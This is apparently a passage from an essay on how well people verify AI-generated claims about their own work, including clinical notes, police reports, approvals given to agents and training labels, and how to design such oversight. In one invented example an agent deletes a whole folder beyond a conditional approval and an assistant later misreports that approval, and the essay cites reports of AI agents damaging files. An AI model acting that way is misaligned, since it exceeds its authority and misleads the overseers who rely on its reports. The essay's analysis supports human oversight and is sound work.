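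They had also been asked to look for errors, which people aren't normally asked to do when they sign notes. Even with regular reminders, they rated a median of 11 drafts each instead of the 20 requested. The company that made the scribe also measured how much the physicians edited another 960 notes before finishing them. They left 14.9% of the notes unchanged, and the median note had 9% of its words changed.

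Physicians may have read many of the untouched notes and found nothing to change, since they gave a perfect score to 68% of the drafts they rated. A heavily edited note can still be inaccurate, because a doctor can rewrite the treatment plan and overlook an invented examination earlier in the note. The average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% for one physician to 69.3% for another, and this difference may reflect their writing preferences as much as how carefully they checked the drafts.

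Surveys have a similar problem, because people can report only the errors they notice. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, 44% of 141 British family doctors who used scribes said they found errors in 10–30% of their documents.

### Errors that get past the reviewer

The clearest figures on missed errors come from an experiment with replies to patients rather than notes of visits. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes how Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care doctors AI-drafted replies to 18 messages from fictitious patients. Four of the replies contained errors. Doctors sent between 35% and 45% of the faulty replies unedited, according to epocrates, and 13 to 15 of the 20 failed to correct an error adequately, so roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the errors got through. Medical Economics reports that all but one of the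 doctors sent at least one faulty reply.

If 31.3% of drafts contained one error each, and doctors missed errors in their own notes as often as the doctors in the experiment did, 20–23% of signed notes would still contain an error. This is only a rough guess. Doctors checking their own notes can remember the visit, which the doctors in the experiment could not, but they may also be rushed because other patients are waiting.

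A study at NYU Langone Health in New York also tested people who had little or nothing to remember. According to *Evaluating hospital course summarization*, ten trainee doctors spent ten minutes reading the records of randomly assigned patients. They then had three minutes to edit two summaries, one by a physician and one by an AI, without knowing which was which. They changed a smaller share of the AI's text, although senior doctors found more inaccuracies in it, as Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* reports. Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated system produces and overlook signs that it is wrong. Unless the trainees guessed which summary was the AI's, its polished prose is a likelier explanation for their lighter editing than trust in AI.

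People can show automation bias even when the evidence is in front of them. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced radiologists, and from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced. So a doctor may accept a false draft even when they can replay the recording.

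None of these experiments measured how many errors remain after clinicians review and sign notes of their own visits. Raka, Van Deusen and Wiberg (2026), in *From authoring to editing*, point out that the case for scribes assumes that the reviewer can find errors and that the review happens. They conclude that published evidence establishes neither assumption.

Sorin and Klang (2026) warn in *AI Scribe Safety* that later notes, referrals and other AI tools may repeat a mistake in a signed note. If an AI scribe invented an examination and the clinician signed the note, it would seem to confirm an AI's later claim that "you examined the rash". A coding agent's false commit message can seem to confirm a later claim in much the same way.

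### Police reports from body cameras

Police departments use similar software. Draft One, from the body-camera company Axon, writes the narrative part of a police report from the camera's audio, according to Techdirt's *Anchorage Police Department* (2025). The officer then reviews, edits and signs the report. Police in Anchorage, Alaska, dropped the software after a three-month trial because it hadn't saved them time. Axon says it halves the time needed to write a report, which appeals to short-staffed departments, according to Daily Press' *Police departments weigh using AI to write drafts of officers’ reports* (2026). By September 2026, a small but growing number of Michigan departments were using AI for reports, according to KGTV's *Police departments are turning to AI for help writing up their reports* (2026).

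A draft made from audio has no direct information about what the officer saw or about reasons the officer never said aloud, so the officer has to add these from memory or from the video. The software can also misinterpret the audio. In Heber City, Utah, a television was playing *The Princess and the Frog* during a police call, and the resulting draft stated that the officer had turned into a frog. SmarterArticles' *AI Police Reports and Fair Trials* (2026) quotes the department's Sergeant Rick Keel as saying, "That's when we learned the importance of correcting these AI-generated reports."

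SmarterArticles argues that a plausible error is much more dangerous than an absurd one like the frog in the Heber City report. In its example, a suspect reached "toward" his waistband, but the report says he reached "into" it, which suggests that he was going for a gun. An officer who saw the movement for half a second might not remember it well enough to object, and one who did remember might skim past the word at the end of a shift. The Heber City case, like the invented quotations that reached the news, can't show how often either happens.

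### The officer's signature and the first draft

California's law on AI-written police reports, SB 524, took effect on 1 January 2026 (Vince, 2025, *New Calif. Law Outlines New AI Police Reporting Guidelines*). Each report must disclose that an AI wrote all or part of it and name the program. The officer must also sign to confirm that they reviewed the report and that its facts "are true and correct" (text in GovBuddy, *SB 524*).

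An analysis for the California Assembly warned that officers who rely too much on AI may review reports less critically, so the law's main guarantee of accuracy depends on a review that AI may weaken. The signature also carries a lot of weight in court. Kate Chatfield of the California Public Defenders Association, which sponsored the bill, said in a California Senate press release that police narratives too often "become the default truth".

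SB 524 also requires police to keep the AI's first draft for as long as they keep the report. According to AGORA's summary, they must record who used the AI and which footage it drew on, and the draft does not count as the officer's own statement. EFF supported the bill because Axon's software otherwise makes it hard to tell which parts of a report an officer wrote.

A saved draft shows what the officer changed, but an auditor also needs the footage to tell what the officer should have changed. With the draft, the footage and the signed report, the auditor could count the errors in the draft and how many of them the officer left in, at least for facts that the camera captured.

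The first draft may matter even more if the officer has to testify. A trial can take place months or years later, and officers commonly reread their reports to prepare. An officer who signed a report containing a false detail may repeat it in court, as people often repeated false details in the experiments on memory blindness. For example, the officer may sincerely testify that the suspect reached into his waistband, without knowing that the phrase came from the software.

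The saved draft would at least show whether the phrase was there before the officer edited the report. If it was, the AI might still have taken it from something the officer said on camera, so a lawyer would need to check the recording.

### What member checking adds

Qualitative researchers asked people to confirm accounts of their own words long before AI scribes existed. In a practice called member checking, they send interviewees a transcript, quotations or a summary of the findings and ask for corrections.

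People usually change very little. In *The psychological process and support needs of HIV-positive individuals*, 15 interviewees received their transcripts within a week, and 12 made no changes. In *Differentiated instruction in EFL classrooms*, 18 of 20 teachers and teacher educators made none. The other five people in the two studies asked only for small changes, such as clearer wording.

These results don't show that the interviewees would have caught a mistake. The researchers had typed up recordings, so there may have been few mistakes, and they did not insert any to see who would notice. When Stille and colleagues inserted changes, participants missed many of them.

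Many people don't take part in member checking. Only 7 of 31 participants did in *Digital Health Needs of Women With Postpartum Depression*, and only 2 of 15 asked for their transcript in *Co-developing a Mental Health and Wellbeing Chatbot With and for Young People*. In the postpartum depression study, four of the seven women who took part suggested changes, a much higher share than in the studies of teachers and people with HIV. They could help with specific problems, such as words the transcriber couldn't make out, which may be easier than judging whether a whole transcript is accurate. But seven volunteers are too few to be sure of this.

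People may also hesitate to correct a researcher. *I Was Having My Midlife Fat Crisis* mentions criticism that power differences make member checking ineffective for verification. In *‘If You Don't Speak Up, It Will Eat You Up’*, a study of why hospital staff keep quiet about problems, the researchers sent summaries to all 17 participants and nobody asked for changes. They recorded this without assuming it meant agreement.

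Other researchers limit what they ask people to check. *Exploring right ventricular function applicability in a prediction model* describes a plan to show parents of premature babies their interview transcripts within two weeks, but not the analysis several months later. By then some parents might be hard to reach, and the request would take their time and could remind them of a painful period.

### Forgotten or barely read

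The three practices differ in ways that affect both memory and attention.

| | Clinical note | Police report | Member checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | Often hours | Often the same shift, but testimony may come much later | Often a week or more |
| Access to a recording | Depends on the scribe and how long the clinic keeps the audio | Body-camera footage | Researchers have the recording, interviewees usually get a transcript or summary |
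| Workload | Many notes a day | Reports compete with other duties | One document, but in the person's own time |
| What a confirmation is taken to prove | The clinician reviewed the note and takes responsibility for it | In California, the officer reviewed the report and its facts are true | The account is a fair one, though some researchers doubt this |

Clinicians and officers who sign on the same day should have the least trouble remembering what happened, but they have strong reasons to hurry. American physicians spend about two hours on electronic records for every hour with patients, according to *Beyond Time Saved*. Raka and colleagues cite a study of five medical centres in which clinicians who adopted scribes saved an average of 13 minutes per eight hours of scheduled time. Spending one more minute on each of 13 notes would use up that saving.

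People seem to check more carefully when the stakes are higher. *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* found that clinicians who faced more scrutiny over billing and legal risk, and whose notes required more complex reasoning, reported putting more effort into corrections. Better memory is unlikely to explain the extra effort.

In the experiments with patient messages, hospital summaries and mammograms, people missed many errors even though forgetting couldn't be the cause. Some reviewers may have been careless, while others may have read the text properly but lacked the time or knowledge to see what was wrong. People who sign clinical notes and police reports may also have forgotten what happened, and the final text doesn't reveal which of these causes led them to miss an error.

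The type of error sometimes suggests whether a doctor didn't read the note or didn't remember the conversation. If the note of a phone call includes a physical examination, the doctor who signed it probably didn't read that line, because few people forget within hours that they only spoke to a patient by phone. But a doctor who signs a note saying the patient's mother had cancer, when it was the grandmother, may well have forgotten what the patient said, particularly after a long day of similar conversations.

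Sorin and Klang argue that omissions are difficult to detect because a doctor would have to recall the missing fact without a prompt from the note. But Fox and colleagues point out that the doctors who reviewed replies to patient messages caught omissions about as often as other errors. Those doctors could compare each reply with the message it answered, whereas a doctor reviewing a note may have only memory to check it against.

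Software could record how long a draft was open before the doctor signed it. At 240 words a minute, a 400-word note takes 100 seconds to read, so a doctor who signs it after five seconds can't have read it all. A longer time doesn't prove that the doctor read it, because the note may have been open while they were on the phone.

An experiment could separate the two causes by planting two kinds of error in draft notes on clinicians' own visits. Some errors would contradict something else in the note, and others would be noticeable only to someone who remembered the visit. Clinicians who barely read the draft would miss both kinds, while those who read it but had forgotten the visit would catch mainly the first. Fox and colleagues propose testing what clinicians catch in the notes from the 142 consultations in their study. That would usefully test how well people read, but clinicians who weren't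 part of those consultations couldn't check the notes from memory.

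## How much a confirmation or a denial is worth

A colleague who asks "did you approve this?" usually has some idea of the answer already, if only because they know how often the AI gets such things right. The reply should change their estimate by an amount that depends on the likelihood ratio:

odds after a "yes" = odds before it × (hit rate ÷ false-alarm rate)

The odds that a claim is true are the chance that it is true divided by the chance that it is false. If nine in ten of an assistant's claims are true, the odds before the person answers are 9 to 1. A "no" multiplies those odds by the share of true claims that the person denies, divided by the share of false claims that the person denies.

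Doctors can interpret test results with the same rule. Habibzadeh (2025), in *Diagnostic tests performance indices*, gives the example of a blood test for prostate cancer that is positive for 72% of men with the disease and 7% of men without it, a likelihood ratio of about 10. If an 80-year-old man has an 80% chance of cancer before the test, a positive result raises it to about 98%. If a 25-year-old man has a 0.5% chance, a positive result raises it to under 5%.

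### A thousand claims on familiar topics

The best available rates for people checking their own work come from the week-old sentences in the experiment by Zindulka and colleagues. They give these likelihood ratios:

- familiar topic: 0.869 ÷ 0.392 = 2.2
- unfamiliar topic: 0.869 ÷ 0.182 = 4.8

If a claim has a 50% chance of being true, a "yes" raises that chance to 69% on a familiar topic and to 83% on an unfamiliar one.

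Most assistants are probably right more often than that. Suppose one makes 1,000 claims about people's work on familiar topics, and 100 of them are false. People confirm about 782 of the 900 true claims and deny the other 118. They confirm 39 of the false claims and deny 61. About a third of the 179 denials therefore point to a real error. The middle row of the table shows this case, and the other rows show a much worse assistant and a much better one.

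| False claims per 1,000 | False claims confirmed | False claims denied | True claims denied | Confirmations that are wrong | Denials that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 196 | 304 | 66 | 31% | 82% |
| 100 | 39 | 61 | 118 | 5% | 34% |
| 10 | 4 | 6 | 130 | 0.5% | 4.5% |

People's memories are equally good in every row, and a denial is always stronger evidence than a confirmation, since it multiplies the odds that the claim is false by 4.6 (0.608 ÷ 0.131). Most denials in the lower two rows are wrong only because true claims far outnumber false ones there.

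This is why a more accurate AI makes a correct objection easier to dismiss. A manager who checked all 136 denials in the bottom row would find that the AI had been right 130 times. After the first twenty or so, the manager might reasonably start to think that people forget what they did, and stop checking. But a denied claim is still four or five times as likely to be false as one picked at random. If each lookup takes two minutes, checking all the denials would take about four and a half hours and catch six of the ten errors. That seems well worth doing for approvals of large payments, but perhaps not for summaries of routine meetings.

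Confirmations have the opposite problem. In the bottom row, 99.5% of confirmed claims are true, which makes the people confirming them look very reliable, but someone who confirmed every claim without reading any would be right about 99% of them.

A denial is much more likely to be right if the person seldom rejects true claims. If people denied 2% of true claims instead of 13%, about 77% of the denials in the middle row and 23% of those in the bottom row would be right. The estimates by Zindulka and colleagues suggest that 2% is possible for work people did entirely alone, compared with 12% for work they did entirely with a chatbot. So it helps to ask how the person did the work before dismissing their objection.

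The bottom row may still be too optimistic, because it assumes that people catch the same share of false claims however rare those are. In the experiment, a third of the sentences were ones the participants had never seen. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms showing cancer and 50 without it to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. The specialists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers than when they reviewed the same 100 cases in a single session, where half showed cancer. Someone who has confirmed 99 true claims in a row may likewise stop expecting a false one, although remembering a decision is a different task from looking for a tumour.

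### "This idea was yours"

Claims about who had an idea are harder to confirm. When participants had written the sentence themselves, they claimed most of the chatbot's ideas as well as their own, so the likelihood ratio is low:

0.924 ÷ 0.623 = 1.5

If 100 of 1,000 such claims are false, people confirm 62 of the false ones, and 7% of all their confirmations are wrong. That is hardly better than the 10% error rate before anyone answered. If the chatbot supplied half of the ideas that someone wrote up, and that person says an idea was their own, the chance that it was theirs rises from 50% to only 60%.

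Asking how sure the person is doesn't help either, because confidence was a poor guide in these cases. A denial is more useful. People disowned 37.7% of the chatbot's ideas but only 7.6% of their own, so a denial is about five times as likely when the claim is false as when it is true.

A "yes" is about twice as strong as evidence when the chatbot wrote the sentence. Participants then claimed 64.0% of their own ideas and 20.7% of the chatbot's, so they were 3.1 times as likely to claim an idea if it was theirs. People who claimed an idea despite the chatbot's wording may have really remembered it. All of these figures exclude solutions that participants didn't recognise.

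### Asking the same person again

Someone who doubts a confirmation may ask again. If the two answers were independent, their likelihood ratios would multiply, so two confirmations on a familiar topic would have a combined ratio of 2.2 × 2.2, or about 4.8. Two colleagues who both remember the same meeting might come close to this, provided they haven't both read the AI's summary of it.

When someone answers twice, both answers rely on the same memory, so whatever misled them the first time will usually mislead them again. As an invented example, suppose that people who have confirmed a true claim confirm it again 97% of the time, and people who have confirmed a false one do so 90% of the time. The second confirmation then multiplies the odds that the claim is true by only 0.97 ÷ 0.90, or 1.08, and the two confirmations together multiply them by 2.4.

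Asking a question once can also change the answer the next time. *Test a Witness's Memory of a Suspect Only Once*, by Wixted, Wells, Loftus and Garrett, explains that seeing a suspect in a police line-up leaves a memory of the face, which makes it feel more familiar at the next test even if the suspect is innocent. Many witnesses who confidently identified a defendant in court also testified that they had been unsure at first, or had not picked the defendant at all. In *One and Done*, published by the Association for Psychological Science, Wixted argues that every test after the first measures a contaminated memory and contaminates it further.

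According to *The effects of repeated lineups and delay on eyewitness identification*, witnesses often repeat a mistake from one line-up in the next when the suspect is the only person who appears in both. In one experiment, people who had already seen an innocent person in a line-up were more likely to identify that person later.

An AI's claim about someone's work could have the same effect. Suppose an employee says on Monday that they didn't approve a change. On Friday their manager asks, "Are you sure? The assistant says you did," and the employee thinks perhaps they did. The manager should give more weight to Monday's answer, because by Friday the employee has heard the claim twice and may feel pressure to agree. Asking again makes more sense if the manager brings the email in which the employee discussed the change, because the employee then has more than memory to go on.

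### Measuring a checker with planted claims

An organisation can measure its own rates instead of relying on those from somebody else's experiment. It can mix known false claims with the AI's real ones and count how many of the false claims people accept.

Other fields already test people on cases with known answers. Airport security software in the United States projects images of fictitious weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays, and clinical laboratories have to process samples whose results the regulator knows but they don't. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) proposes a similar test for staff who review AI agents' work inside AI companies. It reports that researchers have tested the automated monitors this way, but that nobody has published a comparable test of the human reviewers.

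Suppose an employee accepts 20 out of 50 planted claims. The best estimate of their false-alarm rate is 40%, but with only 50 claims the true rate could be quite different. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, show that the standard textbook formula for the margin of error is unreliable, and for small samples they recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval:

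(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share accepted (0.4), n is the number of planted claims (50), and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval runs from about 28% to 54%. With a hit rate of 86.9%, the likelihood ratio for a "yes" from this employee could therefore be between 1.6 and 3.1.

Narrowing the margin of error to five percentage points either way would take about 370 planted claims. Someone who checks 20 claims a week, one of them planted, would need almost a year to collect even 50. Pooling a team's results would be faster but would hide any differences between its members.

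The organisation also has to count how often people deny true claims. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, point out that somebody who rejected everything would otherwise seem to have perfect detection. They combine the two rates in a measure of how well a person tells true from false, however readily that person says yes:

sensitivity = Φ⁻¹(hit rate) − Φ⁻¹(false-alarm rate)

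Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion into standard deviations on the normal curve. For a hit rate of 86.9% and a false-alarm rate of 39.2%, the sensitivity is 1.12 + 0.27, or about 1.4.

Suppose people then become more cautious, perhaps after a warning, and accept only 18.2% of false claims. If their sensitivity hasn't changed, they will also accept only 69% of true ones. A "yes" is now 3.8 times as likely for a true claim as for a false one, up from 2.2, but a "no" is only 2.6 times as likely for a false claim as for a true one, down from 4.6. An organisation that counted only the planted false claims would mistake its staff's added caution for better checking.

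### Making planted claims realistic

If the planted claims are too easy to reject, the test will make people look better at checking than they are. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes this problem in a test of AI reviewers that used 100 planted errors, ten in each of ten research papers. The errors were at first so basic that the AI models caught them at once. Making good errors required deleting text as well as inserting mistakes, such as removing the sentence that explained how the researchers had calculated their main measure.

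For claims about past work, the equivalent would be to leave out a condition. If someone approved a change "once the legal team has signed off", the planted claim could be just that they approved it. Mistakes the same AI has already made, adapted to other people and documents, are probably the best templates. Gan and Gan note that a test measures detection only of the kinds of error it contains, so the set should include decisions that never happened, somebody else's work, and real work described wrongly.

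People may also get better at catching only the kinds of error included in the test. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students searched for rare letters among similar-looking ones. In one experiment, students also did extra trials that contained a target and got feedback on whether they had found it. This raised detection in the ordinary trials from 68% to 76%. In another, students looked for two different letters, but the extra trials contained only one of them. They got better at finding that letter but not the other.

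Planting many false claims gives a result sooner, but it also makes false claims more common than usual, so people may become more alert. Evans and colleagues avoided this by adding their cases slowly. Pistillo and colleagues also warn that reviewers behave differently when they suspect a test, so the results probably overstate how much reviewers would catch in ordinary work.

Finally, someone has to check each planted claim against a record to make sure it is false, so the method works best for documents and code. It can't easily test people on claims about spoken decisions, where they rely most on memory.

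### Correcting planted claims afterwards

When an employee accepts a planted claim, their employer has given them a false belief about their own work and has a duty to correct it. Greene, Ryan and colleagues (2024) note in *Unringing the bell* that most psychological associations require researchers to explain a deception afterwards, and that false memories can otherwise last for months or years.

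The correction should name the false claim. In *Debriefing works*, Greene and Murphy (2023) followed up 1,547 people a week after showing them invented news stories about COVID-19 and telling them in detail which were false. Fewer people remembered or believed the invented stories than in the original study. Greene and Murphy also cite evidence that a general explanation is usually not enough. "You did not approve the supplier change on 3 March, we made that up" would therefore be a better correction than "Some of last month's claims were tests."

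Airport screeners learn immediately that a weapon they have spotted was a test image. Employees could learn just as quickly that a claim was a test, including those who rejected it, since they have also read it and may later find it familiar. The organisation should also delete the claim from its files and from the assistant's stored profile of the employee. Otherwise the assistant might repeat it a year later, with what looks like a record to support it.

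Corrections don't work for everyone. Greene and colleagues report that in the earlier experiment with repeated interviews about childhood, about a quarter of the people questioned most suggestively still accepted or remembered the false event a year later. One sentence about a supplier is much milder than those interviews, but it would still be wrong to plant a claim that someone had bullied a colleague or hidden a mistake.

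### How far the borrowed rates apply

The figures of 2.2 and 1.5 are for single sentences after about a week, and Zindulka and colleagues say it is unclear how a longer or shorter delay would change the results. After a year, people would probably recognise less of their own work, which would make their denials less reliable. If they had spent weeks on a real report, they should recognise more of it, and their denials should be more reliable.

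An AI's paraphrasing would probably lower the hit rate, while its habit of stating claims as facts may lead people to accept more of them, true or false. In the survey by Barari and colleagues, a chatbot asked people to confirm how it had categorised their answers. If the human coders were right, a "yes" about people's reasons for an economic opinion was worth at most 1.1.

Higher stakes could make people check more carefully, but they also give people reasons to answer dishonestly. A "yes" should count for more than 2.2 when the person has little to gain from it, such as when they admit to approving a change that lost the company a customer, and for less when they would get the credit for a success.

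Experts can miss rare errors, as the mammography specialists did, and people can also miss errors in work they are in the middle of doing. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes introduced faults without any visible sign of failure. They were often highly confident when they missed these faults, and some misinterpreted evidence of a fault.

Error rates measured for a medical test in one group of patients may also be wrong for another group. Habibzadeh cites a review of 416 studies in which tests had a higher false-positive rate where the disease was more common, although in theory the rate should stay the same. If people who check claims behave the same way, they will accept a larger share of the false claims when most of the claims they see are true.

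Suppose 100 of 1,000 claims are false and people still accept 86.9% of the true ones. Most denials are then mistaken whether people accept 20% or 60% of the false claims, with 40% of denials right in the first case and 25% in the second. The share changes much more if people hardly ever deny true claims, as in the earlier example where 77% of denials were right. An organisation that can measure only one thing before deciding how seriously to take objections should therefore measure how often its staff deny work they really did. It can do that using only true claims, without deceiving anyone.

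## Building oversight that relies on the person named

An organisation that has measured how often its staff accept false claims and deny true ones must still decide what to ask them. Many people already help oversee AI by confirming statements about themselves. Users of AI agents approve actions and may later confirm what they authorised. Authors check AI summaries of their papers, users correct what an assistant has stored about them, and annotators confirm which response they preferred. Each of these people can answer some questions well from memory and should look up the rest.

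### Approving what an agent does

People who approve an agent's actions often don't know what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and people's files, and found that the user's review had contributed to the problem in 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking, because the alternative was to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, users had approved a command from a prompt that didn't show what it would do to their files. (A few reports involved both.)

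A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the script run any code it contains, which could delete a folder. If an assistant later says "you approved this deletion", even a perfect memory of the prompt wouldn't tell the user whether the claim was fair, because they approved the command without knowing about the deletion.

Approving many requests also makes each one easier to forget. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review when in a hurry. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), however, cites usage data showing that experienced users of Claude Code interrupted the agent more often, even though they also turned on automatic approval more often.

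Users can probably say what job they gave an agent and whether they stopped it, but oversight should rely on a log to establish which commands they approved. This is an inference from Krüger and Hebig's interviews, in which developers remembered what a file was for much better than the details of its methods.

People might find approval requests easier to read and remember if there were fewer of them. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's report that Claude Code shows 84% fewer of these requests when it can act freely inside a sandbox, a closed-off area that limits the damage it can do. Some other agents ask the user to approve a plan instead of each step. A plan is closer to the gist that people remember, but it may not mention every deletion. Nobody appears to have tested whether either approach helps people remember what they approved.

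### Summaries, stored profiles and preferences

Authors should be good at judging whether a summary gets their argument right. Lisa Feldman Barrett could reject an invented quotation about emotions partly because it contradicted a position she had long held. Numbers, dates and conditions are harder to check from memory. An author who wrote that a drug worked in patients under 60 may read "the drug worked" and not notice that the age limit is missing. Judging the argument from memory and looking up the details in the paper would be safer. No published study appears to have measured how many errors authors catch in AI summaries of their own papers.

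Users are a better source than any record on where they live now and how they like their emails written, so an assistant should accept their corrections on these points. They are less reliable on what they said last spring, and they may not know whether they told the assistant something or the assistant inferred it. An interface can help by showing the message behind each entry, as the one in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* does. The assistant shouldn't treat an uncorrected entry as confirmed, since respondents in the survey by Barari and colleagues let many doubtful categories stand.

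The case for having people confirm their own past choices is weakest for annotators, since those in *Aligning to Illusions* missed 91% of the swaps. Developers use such choices to train reward models, which learn to score an AI's responses. In another experiment, Wu swapped the preferred and rejected responses in some of the training data. With 10% of the pairs swapped, one reward model's accuracy on a standard test fell by only 0.9 percentage points, which a developer could easily overlook. Yet swapping about 16% of the pairs halved the average gap between its scores for preferred and rejected responses. For a larger model, halving the gap took swapping about 33%.

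The annotator's first click is better evidence of their preference than a later "yes, I chose that one". To check the click, a developer could show the annotator the same pair again, without revealing the earlier choice, and see whether they pick the same response. A match wouldn't prove that the annotator remembered anything, but the developer only needs to know whether the preference is stable. *Aligning to Illusions* recommends similar consistency checks, and also asking annotators to state their criteria before they choose, but it didn't test either.

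### One claim about a deletion

Decisions need a more careful procedure because having someone choose again can't show what they decided the first time. Suppose an agent has deleted a folder of customer data, and in June an assistant is about to tell a manager, "You approved this deletion on 3 March."

1. Before showing the claim, the system asks the manager, "What do you remember about any decision on the customer data in early March?" The manager writes an answer, which can be "nothing", and says how sure they are.
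2. The system shows the original entry, with the exact wording, the time, the account that gave the approval, the files it covered and the request as it appeared on the manager's screen.
3. The manager compares the claim with the entry and with their own answer. They check whether an approval took place, whether they gave it, and whether it covered this deletion.
4. If there is no entry, or if the entry conflicts with what the manager remembers, a colleague looks for other evidence, such as emails, backups and server logs.

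In this invented case, the manager writes, "I agreed to clear out some test files. Fairly sure." The entry for 3 March reads, "Yes, delete the test files once Sam has a backup." The agent deleted the whole folder, and Sam never made a backup. The assistant had the right person and date, but the manager hadn't approved this deletion. If the manager had seen only the assistant's claim, they would probably have confirmed it, because they remembered approving a deletion in the spring.

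| What the manager wrote first | Original entry | What to put on file |
|---|---|---|
| Remembers approving this deletion | Covers it | Approved, with a link to the entry |
| Remembers nothing | Covers it | Approved according to the entry, but not remembered |
| Remembers refusing | Covers it | Disputed, until a colleague finds out who could have made the entry |
| Remembers approving this deletion | None | Approved according to memory only |
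| Remembers nothing | None | No evidence of approval |

If the system logs every approval and the log for that period is complete, a missing entry means the manager almost certainly didn't approve the deletion through that system. A missing entry proves little if part of the log is lost or if managers can also give approval by speaking to a colleague.

Nobody has tested this procedure as a whole, and the evidence for the first step comes from other settings. The questionnaire that helped teenagers identify their swapped chairs came after the false version and warned them about alterations, so it doesn't show how well an open question would work if asked first. An open question can also give away too much. "What did you decide about deleting the customer data on 3 March?" implies that the manager made such a decision. The system also has to ask before anyone has seen the claim, which is impossible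 if the assistant has already emailed it to the team in a summary.

### How courts handle forgotten events

American courts have long dealt with witnesses who can't remember what they once knew. The Federal Rules of Evidence distinguish between using a document to revive a witness's memory and using it in place of that memory.

Rule 612 covers the first use, in which a witness looks at a document and then testifies from memory. The American Bar Association explains that only the testimony is evidence. The opposing side can demand to see the document, question the witness about it and put the relevant parts before the court. *Section 612. Writing or object used to refresh memory* (2026), from the Commonwealth of Massachusetts' guide to evidence, allows a witness to consult a document when the witness's memory "is exhausted", so the witness has to try to remember first, as the manager does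 in the procedure.

Research on memory suggests that a witness who reads that they approved a deletion may then feel that they remember it. Neither the witness nor the court can easily tell whether this is a real memory or a result of the reading. Rule 612 doesn't prevent this, but it lets the other side find out what the witness read. An organisation could similarly record what someone had seen before they confirmed a claim.

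Rule 803(5) covers the second use. It lets a party have a record read out in court if the witness once knew about the matter but can no longer recall it well enough to testify fully and accurately. The witness must have made the record, or adopted it as their own, while the matter was fresh in their memory, and the record must accurately reflect what they knew.

An assistant's June summary of a manager's March decision would fail this test, because the manager neither wrote it nor adopted it at the time. A note the manager wrote on 3 March could pass. A clinical note or police report that an AI drafted and someone signed the same day is harder to judge. The signer adopted it while the matter was fresh, but a quick signature is poor evidence that they compared the text with what they knew.

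If a witness remembers an event differently from how the record describes it, the record doesn't qualify under North Carolina's version of the rule, according to the UNC School of Government's *Recorded Recollection*. A lawyer may still be able to use it to challenge or support what the witness says. The procedure for the deletion likewise marks the approval as disputed instead of automatically accepting the memory or the entry.

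Under Rule 803(7), a party can also use a missing entry to show that something didn't happen, but only if the organisation regularly kept records of such things and nothing suggests those records are untrustworthy.

Courts developed these rules for disputes in which each side has a lawyer looking for weaknesses. When a manager confirms a summary, usually nobody challenges the answer, so an organisation has to build the challenge into its procedure.

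### Checking work that isn't online

Many people already check AI output, but their methods don't suit claims about their own work. In May 2025, Google and the Ad Council, an American non-profit that runs public-service campaigns, surveyed 1,503 people in the United States. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, analysed 890 usable answers to an open question about checking. In 75% of the answers, people said they checked at least sometimes, and 25% mentioned comparing the output with other sources, often through a search engine. The real share who compare sources may be higher, since the question didn't ask about it specifically, but people may also exaggerate how often they check.

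A search engine can't show what an internal report recommended or who approved a deletion. Unpublished work has no online sources to compare it with, except whatever the AI itself has read. Someone used to searching the web may find nothing and then judge the claim by whether it sounds right.

About 11% of respondents said they checked if something looked suspicious or contradicted what they already knew. Kelley and colleagues point out that such people may skip the check when errors are hard to spot. An invented decision that fits someone's usual work is hard to spot. One respondent said they might not check if they knew enough about the subject. Most people would say they know their own past very well, so they may see even less reason to check what an AI says about it.

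Respondents disliked vague reminders that AI makes mistakes but liked advice to check the results, and some wanted to know exactly how. For a claim about someone's own work, a button that opens the original entry is the clearest way to show them how to check it.

### Exact quotations and version histories

The button should lead to the exact words and the lines around them. In the deletion example, a quotation that stopped after "delete the test files" would be accurate but omit the condition about the backup.

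Ordinary software should copy the quotation from the file, because a language model can produce words that the file doesn't contain, as happened with Scott Shambaugh's blog post. A program can also search the file for the quoted words and block any quotation it can't find. This check takes little computing and catches invented wording, but it won't detect when the assistant has misunderstood a real sentence.

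People still have to open the link and read what they find. Kelley and colleagues report that several experimental tools for checking AI output often improved measures such as speed and the share of errors people caught. None of the results they describe concerns people's own past work, so the benefit of an exact quotation there is still a prediction from theory.

A version history is probably the strongest safeguard for claims about code, but it is much weaker evidence of who did the thinking, since an AI agent may have made the change under the programmer's account.

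### Approvals signed when people give them

A version history shows what changed but often not who agreed to it. Several new designs try to fill this gap by recording an approval when someone gives it. One is *AI-Auth* (2026), a draft standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). Before an agent does something sensitive, it requests permission from a separate program called an authorisation server. The server can send a notification to the user's phone, where the user approves or refuses. If the user approves, the server issues a grant, a digital permission that other systems can check. Under the draft, clicking "yes" in the agent's own window isn't enough. This makes sense because the only evidence of approval would otherwise come from the software that requested it.

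*Agent Authenticator* (2026) describes a design that records in more detail what the person agreed to. The user signs a statement of what the agent may do, which actions need fresh approval, and when the permission expires. For each later action, the record shows whether the agent was acting within that general permission and whether a person approved that specific action. If someone did, their signature covers the action's details, so nobody can later attach the signature to the deletion of a different folder.

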